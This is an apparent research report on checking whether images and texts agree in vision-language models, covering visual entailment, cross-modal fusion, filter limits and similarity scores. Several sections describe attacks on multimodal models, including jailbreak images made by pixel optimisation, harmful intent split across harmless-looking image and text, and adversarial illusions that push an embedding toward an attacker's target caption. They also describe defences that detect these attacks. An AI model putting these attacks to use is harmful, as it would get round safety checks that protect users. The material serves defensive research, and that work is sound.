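# Checking images against text in the joint representation of multimodal models

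## What does it mean to check an image against a text?

A consistency check judges whether an image and a text agree. Suppose a radiology report reads "no fracture" but the X-ray shows a broken wrist. The sentence is ordinary medical English and the X-ray is sharp and genuine, so someone who saw only one of them would have no reason to object. A reader can find the error only by comparing the two. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test items) for this task, gives a nearly identical example and two others: a driving system that reports a clear road while its camera films a barrier, and a financial document whose text and scan show different amounts.

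Such conflicts matter for vision-language models, which take an image and a text together and produce text. Users usually assume that the two inputs match. When they don't, a model may answer from only one of them without indicating the conflict. Detecting the conflict first requires a definition of disagreement, and the usual one comes from a task called visual entailment.

### Three relations between an image and a claim

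Xie, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning*, proposed the task with two uses in mind: comparing news stories with their pictures, and comparing court testimony with visual evidence. A claim, here, is a statement in the text that the image could support or refute. The definitions in Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), *Visual Entailment*, allow three relations:

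- The image supports the claim if it gives enough evidence to conclude that the claim is true. The technical label is "entailment".
- The image contradicts the claim if it gives enough evidence to conclude that the claim is false.
- The image leaves the claim undecided if it gives too little evidence for either conclusion. The technical label is "neutral".

In logical notation, an image *i* supports a claim *h* (the "hypothesis") if *i* ⊨ *h* and contradicts it if *i* ⊨ ¬*h*, where ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not". The claim is undecided if neither holds. Strict entailment leaves no room for doubt, and hardly anything follows from a photograph in that sense, since an apparent crack in a bone could be a flaw in the film. The phrase "enough evidence" is less strict, and people differ on how much evidence is enough.

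*VEglue* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for testing visual entailment systems, illustrates all three relations with one picture of a girl standing near a seated boy. The picture supports a sentence that describes the children this way. Erasing the girl makes the picture contradict that sentence. The original picture leaves the sentence "a girl and a boy are waiting for their father" undecided, because nothing in it shows what they are waiting for.

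The undecided label keeps a check from treating every unproven caption as an error, but it is also the least stable label. In *e-SNLI-VE*, Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) corrected SNLI-VE, the dataset that Xie and colleagues built for the task. During this work, three co-authors independently labeled 100 random pairs. All three agreed on 54 pairs, exactly two agreed on 45, and on one pair each chose a different label. The team attributed the disagreements to emotions inferred from faces, matters of taste ("the sign is ugly") and expressions such as "many people". A detector that scores 100% against such labels has also learned the labeling habits of one group of annotators.

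### Hard cases

A negated claim such as "no fracture" is harder to support than to contradict. One visible break contradicts it, but supporting it requires a view of the whole bone, clear enough that a break would show, so a single X-ray from one angle may leave the claim undecided. Models also have trouble with the wording of negated claims. *NAST* (2026) treats "No pneumonia is seen" and "Aerated alveoli are seen" (the air sacs of the lung contain air) as equivalent descriptions of the same chest X-ray, and reports that well-known medical models fail systematically on negation. The weakness extends beyond medicine. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 79,000 examples and found that they often performed at chance level. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) negated questions from existing datasets and found a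 substantial drop in performance across 20 models. Performance on the negated questions first fell and then rose as model size grew, so newer and larger models may do better than these early 2025 results suggest.

Whether an image contradicts a sentence can depend on whether the sentence describes the picture or the scene. We cannot tell from a photograph of two children whether their father is in the next room, so a claim about the scene can remain undecided. Chang and colleagues count the erased girl as a contradiction, which is defensible if the sentence means "The picture shows a girl and a boy". If it means "A girl and a boy were there", it is undecided unless the photograph covers the whole place, because the girl might be standing just outside the frame. Captions usually describe the picture and witness statements usually describe the scene, so a rule that works for a photo archive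 can lead to false accusations in a courtroom.

An image can show exactly how many objects are present without settling whether a vague quantity word applies. If a photograph shows nine people, viewers will differ on whether nine is "many". For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 human ratings of statements with words such as "a few" and "many" across 1,089 images. The number of objects influenced the models' use of these words, as it does people's, but the results were inconsistent across models and evaluation methods. Popordanoska and colleagues avoid the problem by screening out ambiguous answers such as "several" and "medium". This gives cleaner labels but leaves out a kind of claim that is common in ordinary texts.

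Time and place are even harder to check. If a photograph of a flooded street has the caption "Hamburg, this morning", the image contradicts the caption only if it contains a clue, such as shop signs in Portuguese, or trees in full leaf when the month is January. Otherwise the correct label is undecided, even if the photograph is ten years old and shows another city. This is a problem for checking news pictures, because an old photograph with a new caption can pass even a perfect check. Detecting this requires evidence from outside the image, such as the file's recorded date or an earlier publication of the same picture.

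A sarcastic caption can contradict an image literally while its intended meaning matches. Suppose someone posts a photograph of a downpour with the words "Perfect beach weather". A check that uses the literal meaning will flag a contradiction, but the writer means that the weather is terrible, and the image supports that. The definition doesn't settle which meaning to check, because it starts from a claim *h* that somebody has already extracted from the words.

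### How a vision-language model joins its inputs

A typical vision-language model has an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents image or text content. The language model cannot use these embeddings directly, because it works with embeddings of a certain length and has learned from text how to interpret them, so the connector projects the image embeddings into the language model's space. In Qwen3-VL, a family of openly available models, the connector is a two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of image embeddings into one "visual token", according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

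The text takes a shorter route. The system splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up the numbers for each token in a table. It then places both sets in one sequence, usually with the image first:

[*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₘ, *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ]

where each *v* is a visual token and each *t* a text token. At this point nothing has mixed. A different caption would leave every *v* exactly as it was.

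The mixing happens inside the language model, which passes the sequence through a few dozen layers. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the state at position *i* after layer ℓ as

*h*ᵢ(ℓ) = *h*ᵢ(ℓ−1) + *a*ᵢ(ℓ) + *f*ᵢ(ℓ)

Here *f* is the output of a small network that processes each position separately. The term *a* is the output of attention, a weighted sum of information from the positions that *i* can access. The model computes the weights for each input. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so the image can affect the text only through *a*.

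Language models let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the image comes before the text, text positions can attend to the image, but image positions can't attend to the text. The states at the image positions therefore stay the same whatever the user asks, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing is Understanding*. They changed this rule so that image positions could also attend to the question, and measured an average gain of 6.2% on 12 benchmarks across three language models.

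A fused representation consists of internal numbers computed from the image and text together. In an image-first model, it forms at the text positions. Strictly speaking, it exists from the first attention layer onward, because the state at a text position then depends on both inputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether that state holds anything useful so early.

Zhang and colleagues cut the attention from question positions to image positions in LLaVA-1.5-13b, a 40-layer model, over nine layers at a time. They then measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. It fell by about 60% on average when the window was around layers 0 to 4. A smaller drop, about 21% in four of the six question types, appeared near layer 10. The early drop came mainly from cutting attention to patches unrelated to the question, and the later one from cutting attention to patches that showed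 the object in question. In the middle layers, the combined information then moved to the last position of the sequence, from which the model produces its answer.

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, place the important exchange between image and text later. When they removed the image features from the first six layers, the models kept more than 90% of their original performance. Removing the features from five consecutive layers did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in OneVision. The paper describes it as a matter of debate whether the exchange happens in early or middle layers. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in method. A nine-layer window centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8, and the probability of one word can fall without changing the answer.

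Where image and text combine also depends on the model's design. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that in PaliGemma, attention between image and text becomes significant only in the final layers. *Through the LENS* (2026) counts groups of neighbouring internal states that contain both image and text, and finds none at layer 8 of LLaVA, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. Models such as Flamingo keep the visual tokens out of the text sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that text states in these models draw on the visual tokens through separate cross-attention layers. Fusion therefore begins at the first of these layers.

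Some models receive the image at more than one point. Qwen3-VL adds further visual features at the first three layers of its language model, using a variant of a design named DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph and supplied the altered version at only some of the entry points. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when the later entry points received the new colour, compared with 5% when the main one did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, supplying the new colour at the main entry point changed 65–74% of the answers, while supplying it at the later ones changed none. Anyone building a check on fused states therefore has to find the right layer, and sometimes the right entry point, for each model separately.

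### Four places for a check

The earliest place to check is before the model reads the image or the text. Input sanitisation happens here, with a program filtering or altering each input separately. It might reject a corrupted X-ray file or strip suspicious instructions from a report, but it would treat the report the same way whichever X-ray came with it.

A check can also compare two separately computed embeddings, one for the image and one for the text. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes CheXzero, a chest X-ray system that measures how similar an X-ray is to a positive and to a negative description of the same disease, then compares the two similarities to make a diagnosis. The system uses the image and text together only in that final calculation. *Bi-MCQ* cites the view that this kind of similarity is too crude for clinical relations.

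Deeper in the model, a check can use the fused states, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states to test what information they carry. Palacios and colleagues trained such probes on the state at the last position of the prompt, using multiple-choice questions about images. In LLaVA-7B, probe accuracy levelled off around layer 14 of 32, at roughly the accuracy of the full model, so the answer was available well before the model produced a word. This shows that fused states are readable, but the probes were trained to predict answers, so it remains open whether a probe could also detect a contradiction between image and text.

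The last place is the model's predictions or its answer. Popordanoska and colleagues give a model an image, a caption that conflicts with it in one detail, and a question about that detail. The model can choose the answer that fits the image, the answer that fits the caption, an unrelated answer, or "Conflicting information". Unlike a probe on fused states, this test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it also works for commercial models available only over the internet.

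### What a contradiction is not

A contradiction between an image and a text does not show which of them is wrong. Popordanoska and colleagues mention a radiology report that refers to the wrong patient. The report may accurately describe another patient's scan and still contradict the image next to it. A check for contradictions can also miss false claims, so it cannot replace fact-checking. For example, "The patient is 40 years old" may be false, but an X-ray of a wrist will not normally show whether it is.

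Checking an image against a text detects contradictions between them, which is different from detecting attacks. In an attack, someone prepares an input to make the model produce a harmful result. Most contradictions have ordinary causes, such as a typing error or a mixed-up file, and some attacks use an image and a text that are consistent with each other.

Invented details, which researchers call hallucinations, arise in the model's output. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user shows GPT-4o a photograph of parking signs and asks which one applies from 8 am to 8 pm on Saturday. The applicable sign allows two hours of parking, but GPT-4o answers "No Parking". The photograph and the question don't conflict, because the user made no claim. A consistency check can still help if someone runs it on the answer, with "No Parking" as the claim and the photograph as the evidence.

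### Measuring a check

Three measures recur in this field. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result the attacker wanted. If 20 of 50 attempts succeed, the rate is 40%. If a defence reduces the successes to 5 of 50, the rate falls to 10%.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless or consistent inputs that a check wrongly flags. Suppose a hospital runs a check on 1,010 pairs of reports and X-rays, of which 1,000 are consistent and 10 are contradictory. The check flags 50 of the consistent pairs, a false alarm rate of 5%, and 9 of the contradictory ones. Staff then have 59 alarms to review, of which only 9, about 15%, are real. When contradictions are rare, even a low false alarm rate can leave staff reviewing mostly false alarms.

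Many checks give a score instead of a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate two classes over all thresholds. Suppose three contradictory pairs receive the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three consistent pairs receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If each contradictory pair is compared with each consistent one, the contradictory pair has the higher score in eight of the nine comparisons. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A threshold of 0.65 would catch two of the three contradictions with no false alarm, and a threshold of 0.35 would catch all three with one false alarm. The AUROC is the same for both thresholds, so the choice between them is left to the people who would have to deal with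 a missed contradiction, such as a missed fracture, or a false alarm.

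## Why does cleaning each input not reveal a contradiction?

Input sanitisation cleans the image and the text separately, with different tools for each. The simplest image tools, such as JPEG compression and denoisers, remove fine detail, because an attacker may have hidden something in faint pixel patterns. Other tools rebuild the whole image. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code, losing any detail the code doesn't store.

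Attackers sometimes write a forbidden request into a picture, so some tools scan the image for words with optical character recognition (OCR). *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) says that OCR can be effective against such pictures. It fails when the attacker instead tunes the pixels by numerical optimisation, because the image then contains no words.

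On the text side, a filter may reject prompts that contain banned phrases or that a language model rates as very improbable. The improbability check catches the gibberish strings that some attacks need. A paraphraser uses another model to reword the prompt, which disables attacks that depend on an exact string.

Each of these tools checks a single input for defects. In the example of the broken wrist and the report that reads "no fracture", neither input has a defect.

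### What separate filters can catch

A short calculation shows how strict this limit is. It is this report's own derivation, not a published result.

Suppose there are *n* images and *n* captions, and each caption is true of exactly one image, a different one for each caption. They form *n* consistent pairs and *n*(*n* − 1) contradictory ones. A separate filter accepts or rejects each image without seeing the caption, and each caption without seeing the image. A pair passes only if the filter accepts both the image and the caption.

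Suppose a filter checks each image and caption separately and raises no false alarms, so it passes all *n* consistent pairs. It must then accept every image and every caption in the collection. Since it never compares an image with a caption, it also passes every mismatched pair, such as image 1 with caption 2, and catches no contradictions.

Tolerating some false alarms helps only a little. Suppose *n* = 10 and the filter keeps 9 images and their 9 captions. It passes 9 of the 10 consistent pairs, a false alarm rate of 10%. Each of the 9 images can also appear with 8 accepted captions that belong to other images, so 9 × 8 = 72 of the 90 contradictory pairs pass. The filter catches the other 18, or 20%, only because they include the rejected image or the rejected caption.

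In general, let the filter reject *r* of the *n* consistent pairs, so that the false alarm rate is α = *r*/*n*. It must accept both halves of the other *n* − *r* pairs, and these halves can form (*n* − *r*)(*n* − *r* − 1) contradictory pairs, which also pass. The share *D* of contradictions that it catches is therefore limited:

*D* ≤ 1 − (*n* − *r*)(*n* − *r* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)] ≤ 2α

As *n* grows, the middle expression approaches 2α − α², which is close to 2α when false alarms are rare. The hospital's check in Section 1 caught 9 of 10 contradictory pairs at a false alarm rate of 5%. If the contradictions came from mixed-up files, separate filters at the same rate would catch about one of the 10 on average.

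The calculation assumes that contradictory pairs contain the same images and captions as consistent ones, in new combinations. If a forger writes all the false captions in a distinctive style, a text filter can catch them. Test data often contain clues of this kind. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined five public benchmarks of requests whose danger is supposed to depend on the image. In all five, the image alone revealed much of the answer. For one of them, MMSafeAware, a simple classifier using only coarse colour statistics separated safe from unsafe items with an AUROC of 1.

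The team then paired each photograph with both a harmless and a harmful request, so the image alone no longer indicated whether the request was harmful. The wording still did, and a probe that received a plain grey rectangle instead of the photograph reached an AUROC of 0.96. A filter can therefore score well on such data without comparing the image with the text.

To rule out both shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues built groups of four image-text pairs by combining a safe and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to act and one to describe. For example, asking how to serve a dish is dangerous if the food in the photograph is spoiled. Asking for a description of the spoiled food is harmless, and so are both requests when the food is fresh. An image-only score is the same for both requests about the spoiled food, and a text-only score is the same for both scenes. Either way, the dangerous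 pair ties with a harmless one, so no single-input rule can rank it first in more than half of the groups. The calculation above gives the same kind of limit for detecting contradictions.

### How much of a joint look is enough?

The calculation shows that some step has to use both inputs, but not that this step has to use fused states. Suppose one program receives only the images and gives image 1 the number 1, image 2 the number 2, and so on, while another does the same for the captions. A third program that flags every pair with unequal numbers would catch all 90 contradictions without a false alarm, even though the images and captions were processed separately until that comparison. Comparing two embeddings works the same way, with long lists of numbers instead of single numbers.

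Zhang and colleagues used their crossed test, which had 600 groups of four pairs, to measure how much fusion added. Linear probes on fused states ranked the dangerous pair first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2-2.2B, a smaller open model. They then ran the image and the request through each model separately, concatenated the two resulting states, and trained new probes on the combination. These probes reached 93.0% and 85.9%, so most of the signal was available without the image and request interacting inside the model.

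This result probably makes separate encoding look better than it would for contradictions. Danger in the crossed test requires a hazardous scene and a request to act, so a probe can add a hazard score from the image to an action score from the text and flag high totals. Contradictions don't add up in this way. Take two images with scores *u*₁ and *u*₂, and their captions with scores *v*₁ and *v*₂. The consistent pairs have a combined score of

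(*u*₁ + *v*₁) + (*u*₂ + *v*₂)

and the contradictory pairs have a combined score of

(*u*₁ + *v*₂) + (*u*₂ + *v*₁)

which is the same number. Both contradictory pairs therefore cannot score higher than both consistent ones. A linear probe on states placed end to end computes exactly such a sum, so it cannot separate the four pairs. A contradiction check on separate encodings needs an operation that relates one to the other, such as multiplying them entry by entry.

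A small network can also learn the comparison. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) describes one that takes the features extracted from each of *k* inputs and produces *k* + 1 outputs. One output gives the probability that all inputs are clean, and each of the others corresponds to a different input being inconsistent with the rest. With three or more inputs, the network can identify the inconsistent one because most of the others agree. With only an image and a text, there is no majority, so the network can at best detect that they disagree, unless one of them shows other traces of tampering.

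### Safe inputs, unsafe combinations

Attackers can deliberately exploit filters that check the image and the text separately. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that divide a harmful intention between the two inputs, so that each looks harmless and only the combination leads to unsafe behaviour. The inputs need not contradict each other, but as with a contradiction, the problem lies in the pair.

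*VLSU*, by Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple (2026), reports the largest test of this situation. The team collected 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries across 15 categories of harm. Three annotators rated the image alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that refers to something harmful without promoting it, such as a history lesson about a massacre. Three ratings with three possible values give 27 combinations, of which 17 occurred. Some of the others cannot occur, because a pair with a clearly unsafe text is never safe as a whole.

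One pair shows a rooftop with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like". The annotators' scheme classes the image as safe, the sentence as safe and the pair as unsafe, because together they suggest that someone is thinking of suicide. Even perfect filters that check images and text separately would pass every pair in this class, because each half is safe by definition. *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025) required both halves of each pair in its dataset to be safe. It verified the safety of each image, then had a language model answer each query without the image to confirm that the words alone were harmless.

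Palaskar and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models recognise these combinations when given both inputs. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but fell to between 20% and 55% when the image and text were unsafe only in combination. The following table gives the accuracy of six models over the whole dataset.

| Model | Image alone | Text alone | Image and text together |
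|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 79.0% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 70.7% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.2% | 60.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 67.6% | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 69.8% | 75.2% | 60.8% |

The lower figures in the last column don't by themselves prove that the models fail to combine the inputs, because errors about each input can accumulate. If GPT-4o's errors on images and texts were independent, it would get both right in only about 57% of cases. The individual errors are stronger evidence, because in 34% of the wrong answers about a pair, the model had rated both the image and the text correctly.

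Instructions to assess the image, then the text, then the two together helped some models. They raised GPT-4o's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 45.8 to 54.4, but changed the scores of Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL 32B by at most one point. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The limit on separate filters applies to any model, because rating single inputs more accurately would not expose the rooftop pair.

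### Cleaning can preserve or change the meaning

Sanitisers also alter inputs, but they could remove a contradiction without detecting it only if they changed an input's meaning. If cleaning turns an image *i* into *c*(*i*) and preserves its meaning, the new image supports and contradicts the same claims as the old one. In the notation of section 1, *i* ⊨ ¬*h* implies *c*(*i*) ⊨ ¬*h*. For example, a denoised X-ray still shows the broken wrist, and if a paraphraser turns "no fracture" into "the bone is intact", the sentence is still false.

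Cleaning that changes an input's meaning can erase a contradiction or create one. If a denoiser smooths away a hairline crack in an X-ray, the image no longer contradicts a report that says "no fracture", and the only visible evidence of the injury is lost. If a paraphraser drops the "no" from a correct report on a healthy wrist, the report contradicts an X-ray that it originally matched. A tool that processes one input at a time cannot detect either change because it does not compare the image with the text.

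Some image-cleaning tools change a photograph more than others. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) passed unaltered photographs through several tools and classified the results with ImageBind, a model that places images, text and other kinds of data in one embedding space. ImageBind's accuracy was 85% without cleaning and 65% after a plain autoencoder, so on balance a fifth of the photographs lost the content that had identified them. Accuracy fell only to 81% with a diffusion model, which rebuilds an image by removing noise in many small steps, and to 84% with a variational autoencoder, which adds some randomness to the code before redrawing the image. Even these small losses may matter in an X-ray, where the relevant detail can be a thin line.

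### Where cleaning works: adversarial illusions

Akbarian and colleagues built their method for a problem that cleaning can solve. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) had shown that an attacker can alter an image or a sound so that its embedding moves close to unrelated content the attacker chooses. The paper calls this an adversarial illusion. Its experiments used the ImageBind and AudioCLIP embeddings, and one version of the attack also worked on Amazon's commercial Titan embedding.

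To forge a match, the attacker chooses a target text, such as "a man in a prison cell", and computes how each pixel affects the similarity between the image's embedding and the text's. The attacker then adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the similarity and repeats both steps many times, keeping the total change too small to see. In the images that Akbarian and colleagues used, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.09 to 0.72. An illusion can therefore hide a contradiction from any check that compares embeddings, even when a person can see that the photograph and the caption have nothing in common.

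The defence redraws the image with a generative model trained on ordinary pictures. The model reproduces shapes and textures common in photographs and tends to lose the faint pattern that the forgery depends on. The researchers generated ten slightly different reconstructions of each image and took the most frequent classification.

The test of the defence used an image generator to produce a new picture from each embedding, then checked what the picture showed. Without the defence, the attacker's target was the top label for 62% of the attacked images and among the top five for 90%. With variational autoencoders and voting, these figures fell to 0% and 2%. The correct label came first for 43% of the images, about the same as the 42% for images that had been neither attacked nor cleaned. That baseline is low because the generator loses detail. A single reconstruction stopped the attack equally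 well but recovered the correct label for only 22% of the images, so voting helped by recovering the original content.

The paper also estimates how likely an illusion is to survive the vote. If it survives one reconstruction with probability η, then it wins a majority of *N* reconstructions with probability

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *k*) η*ᵏ*(1 − η)*ᴺ⁻ᵏ*, summed over all *k* > *N*/2

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reconstructions out of *N*. For η = 0.1 and *N* = 10, this gives about 0.015%. The formula assumes that the reconstructions fail independently, which is optimistic, since all ten start from the same altered image. The test images also came from the earlier work on illusions, and an attacker who knew about the reconstruction step could try to design a pattern that survives it.

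Cleaning works here because the defect lies in one input. The generative model can use the image alone to remove a pattern that ordinary photographs don't contain. After reconstruction, the average similarity to the attacker's target fell back to 0.12. A check that then compared the photograph with the prison caption might find the mismatch, so reconstruction is useful before a consistency check.

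Reconstruction needs a kind of input that a generative model can redraw. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* that input-level defences usually rely on standard formats, which data such as the tables in a hospital dataset often lack.

### Cleaning first and comparing afterwards

Some defences combine cleaning with a comparison. CIDER, the method of Xu and colleagues, detects images that an attacker has optimised to make a model answer a harmful question. The idea came from an experiment with 40 harmful questions, five attack images and five ordinary ones. The attack images were almost always closer to a given question in embedding space than the ordinary images were, but the similarities varied so much between questions that no single threshold separated the two groups. Denoising lowered the similarity of the attack images,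 but many of them still worked as attacks. However, the size of the drop distinguished the groups well, because the similarity of the ordinary images changed much less.

CIDER therefore computes the embedding of the text and of the original image, runs 350 denoising steps, and computes the image's embedding again after every 50. It raises an alarm if at any of these points

sim(text, original image) − sim(text, denoised image) > τ

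where sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The team set τ so that 95% of the ordinary images in its validation data passed. After an alarm, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise the model receives the original image, so the denoised versions serve only for the comparison.

This procedure uses both inputs, but it is designed to detect tampering and would miss a contradiction between unaltered inputs. Suppose the similarity between the wrist X-ray and "no fracture" is 0.25. Nobody has altered the X-ray, so the similarity after denoising will also be close to 0.25. The difference will be close to zero, and the pair will pass.

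*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) replaces denoising with regeneration. The vision-language model describes the input image, a text-to-image generator draws a new picture from that description, and an image encoder embeds both pictures. If the cosine similarity of the embeddings falls below a threshold, the system treats the input as an attack. The reasoning is that an attack makes the model describe something that isn't in the image. If a manipulated photograph of a dog leads the model to write "a red bus", the generator draws a bus, and the two pictures differ.

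MirrorCheck compares two images, rather than the image with the description, because embedding models are weak at comparing images with text. They often treat a sentence as a bag of words and have trouble with positions and verbs. To make the check harder to evade, one version of MirrorCheck selects the generator and the encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders each time.

MirrorCheck compares the input image with one generated from the model's own description of it, so the user's claim plays no part in the comparison. Given the X-ray and the report, a working model would describe a broken wrist, the generator would draw one, and the two pictures would match, whatever the report said. Feeding the user's caption to the generator instead would turn MirrorCheck into a consistency check, but the generator would then have to draw "no fracture" accurately enough for the difference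 of one thin line to show up in the embeddings.

*DefenSee* (2025) relies on the model it protects to compare the image with the text. The system reads any text in the image, puts it in a template with the user's prompt, and instructs the model to examine the content step by step before answering. Whether the model recognises a dangerous combination depends on an ability that was weak in the VLSU tests.

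## Is a similarity score between image and text enough?

The cheapest way to check an image against a text is to compare their embeddings. Separate encoders produce the image's embedding *v* and the text's embedding *t*, and the check computes their cosine similarity:

cos(*v*, *t*) = (*v*₁*t*₁ + *v*₂*t*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*t*ₙ) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*t*‖)

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The check flags every pair that scores below a threshold. The encoders usually come from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, or from one of its successors.

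Suppose an embedding had only four entries, for a car, a street, a dog and a colour, with the colour entry positive for red and negative for blue. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries without such tidy meanings. A photograph of a blue car in a street might have the embedding (4, 2, 0, −1), which gives these scores:

| Caption | Embedding | Cosine | True of the photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a blue car in a street" | (4, 2, 0, −1) | 1.00 | yes |
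| "a red car in a street" | (4, 2, 0, 1) | 0.90 | no |
| "a street" | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0.44 | yes |
| "a dog" | (0, 0, 4, 0) | 0.00 | no |

A threshold of 0.3 rejects the false caption about the dog but accepts the false one about the red car. A threshold of 0.95 rejects both, but it also rejects "a street", which is true. No threshold sorts these four captions correctly, because the cosine measures how much content a caption shares with the image, and a caption that contradicts the image can still share nearly all of its content.

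### Similarity is not agreement

CLIP's training encourages it to rely on objects more than on the structure of a caption. Training raises the cosine similarity of each image with its own caption and lowers it with the other captions in the same batch. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out that even a very large batch rarely contains two captions with the same content but a different structure, such as "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". Recognising the dog and the grass is usually enough to pick the right caption. When *SuperCLIP* (2025) ranked words by their similarity to images, CLIP's top 20 were almost all names of objects, such as "zebras", "kites" and "hydrant".

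Separate encoding adds another difficulty, because the text encoder cannot use the image to determine which details of the caption will matter. For the caption "Two men in red jackets stand to the left of a closed shop", one photograph may contradict the number of men, another the colour of the jackets, and another the side on which they stand. The text embedding has to retain every detail that some image might contradict, in a form that lets one multiplication with the image embedding reveal the conflict. In a model that fuses its inputs, the text positions can instead attend to the part of the image that shows the jackets.

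The output of CLIP's text encoder changes only slightly when some of these details change. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) edited captions and compared the encoder's summary of each caption before and after the edit. In the last layer, the average cosine similarity between the two summaries was 0.943 when the edit changed a colour and 0.992 when it changed a relation.

Adding an error to a correct description can raise its similarity score. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one plausible but wrong detail to short, correct descriptions of photographs, such as changing "a dog" to "a dog on a skateboard", and checked the test items by hand. On photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes, CLIP gave the correct description the higher score in only 34.0% of cases, where chance is 50%. The figure was 40.2%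 when the wrong detail was an object and 27.8% when it was a relation.

The longer caption may get a higher CLIP score partly because it matches more of the picture. This is still a problem when the score is used as a check, because the same threshold has to apply to short and long captions.

### Attributes and word order

Winoground, a benchmark from 2022, made the problem widely known. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, so only word order determines which caption belongs to which image. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), CLIP-type models scored only slightly above chance. ARO, a benchmark from 2023, tests attributes, relations and word order. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) gives CLIP's accuracy as 63% on both attributes and relations,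 where guessing would give 50%.

Newer encoders have not solved the problem. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP and two model families from 2025, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Earlier benchmarks sometimes let a model reject a wrong caption because it sounded odd. The team avoided this by pairing two computer-generated scenes of simple objects with two captions, each true of one image and false of the other. A model passes an item only if it matches each image to its caption and each caption to its image.

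With ordinary cosine similarity, the models passed between 1.4% and 8.5% of the items. Ranking the four pairings at random would pass one item in six, or about 17%. The models probably did worse than that because they barely distinguished the two images and so tended to prefer the same caption for both, which is always wrong for one of them.

The team then changed the comparison and left the encoders as they were. Their procedure cuts the image into many overlapping crops and splits the caption into phrases. "A black cat and a white dog" becomes "black cat", "white dog" and the full caption. It finds the best crop for each phrase and averages the results:

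score = (1/*M*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(cropᵢ, phraseⱼ)

where *M* is the number of phrases, including the full caption. The following table gives the percentage of items passed. The last four columns break down the results for phrase matching.

| Model | Ordinary cosine | Phrase matching | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Perception Encoder, base | 8.5 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 55.5 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
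| Perception Encoder, large | 3.8 | 52.9 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 4.5 | 47.6 | 94.9 | 68.3 | 7.1 | 20.2 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

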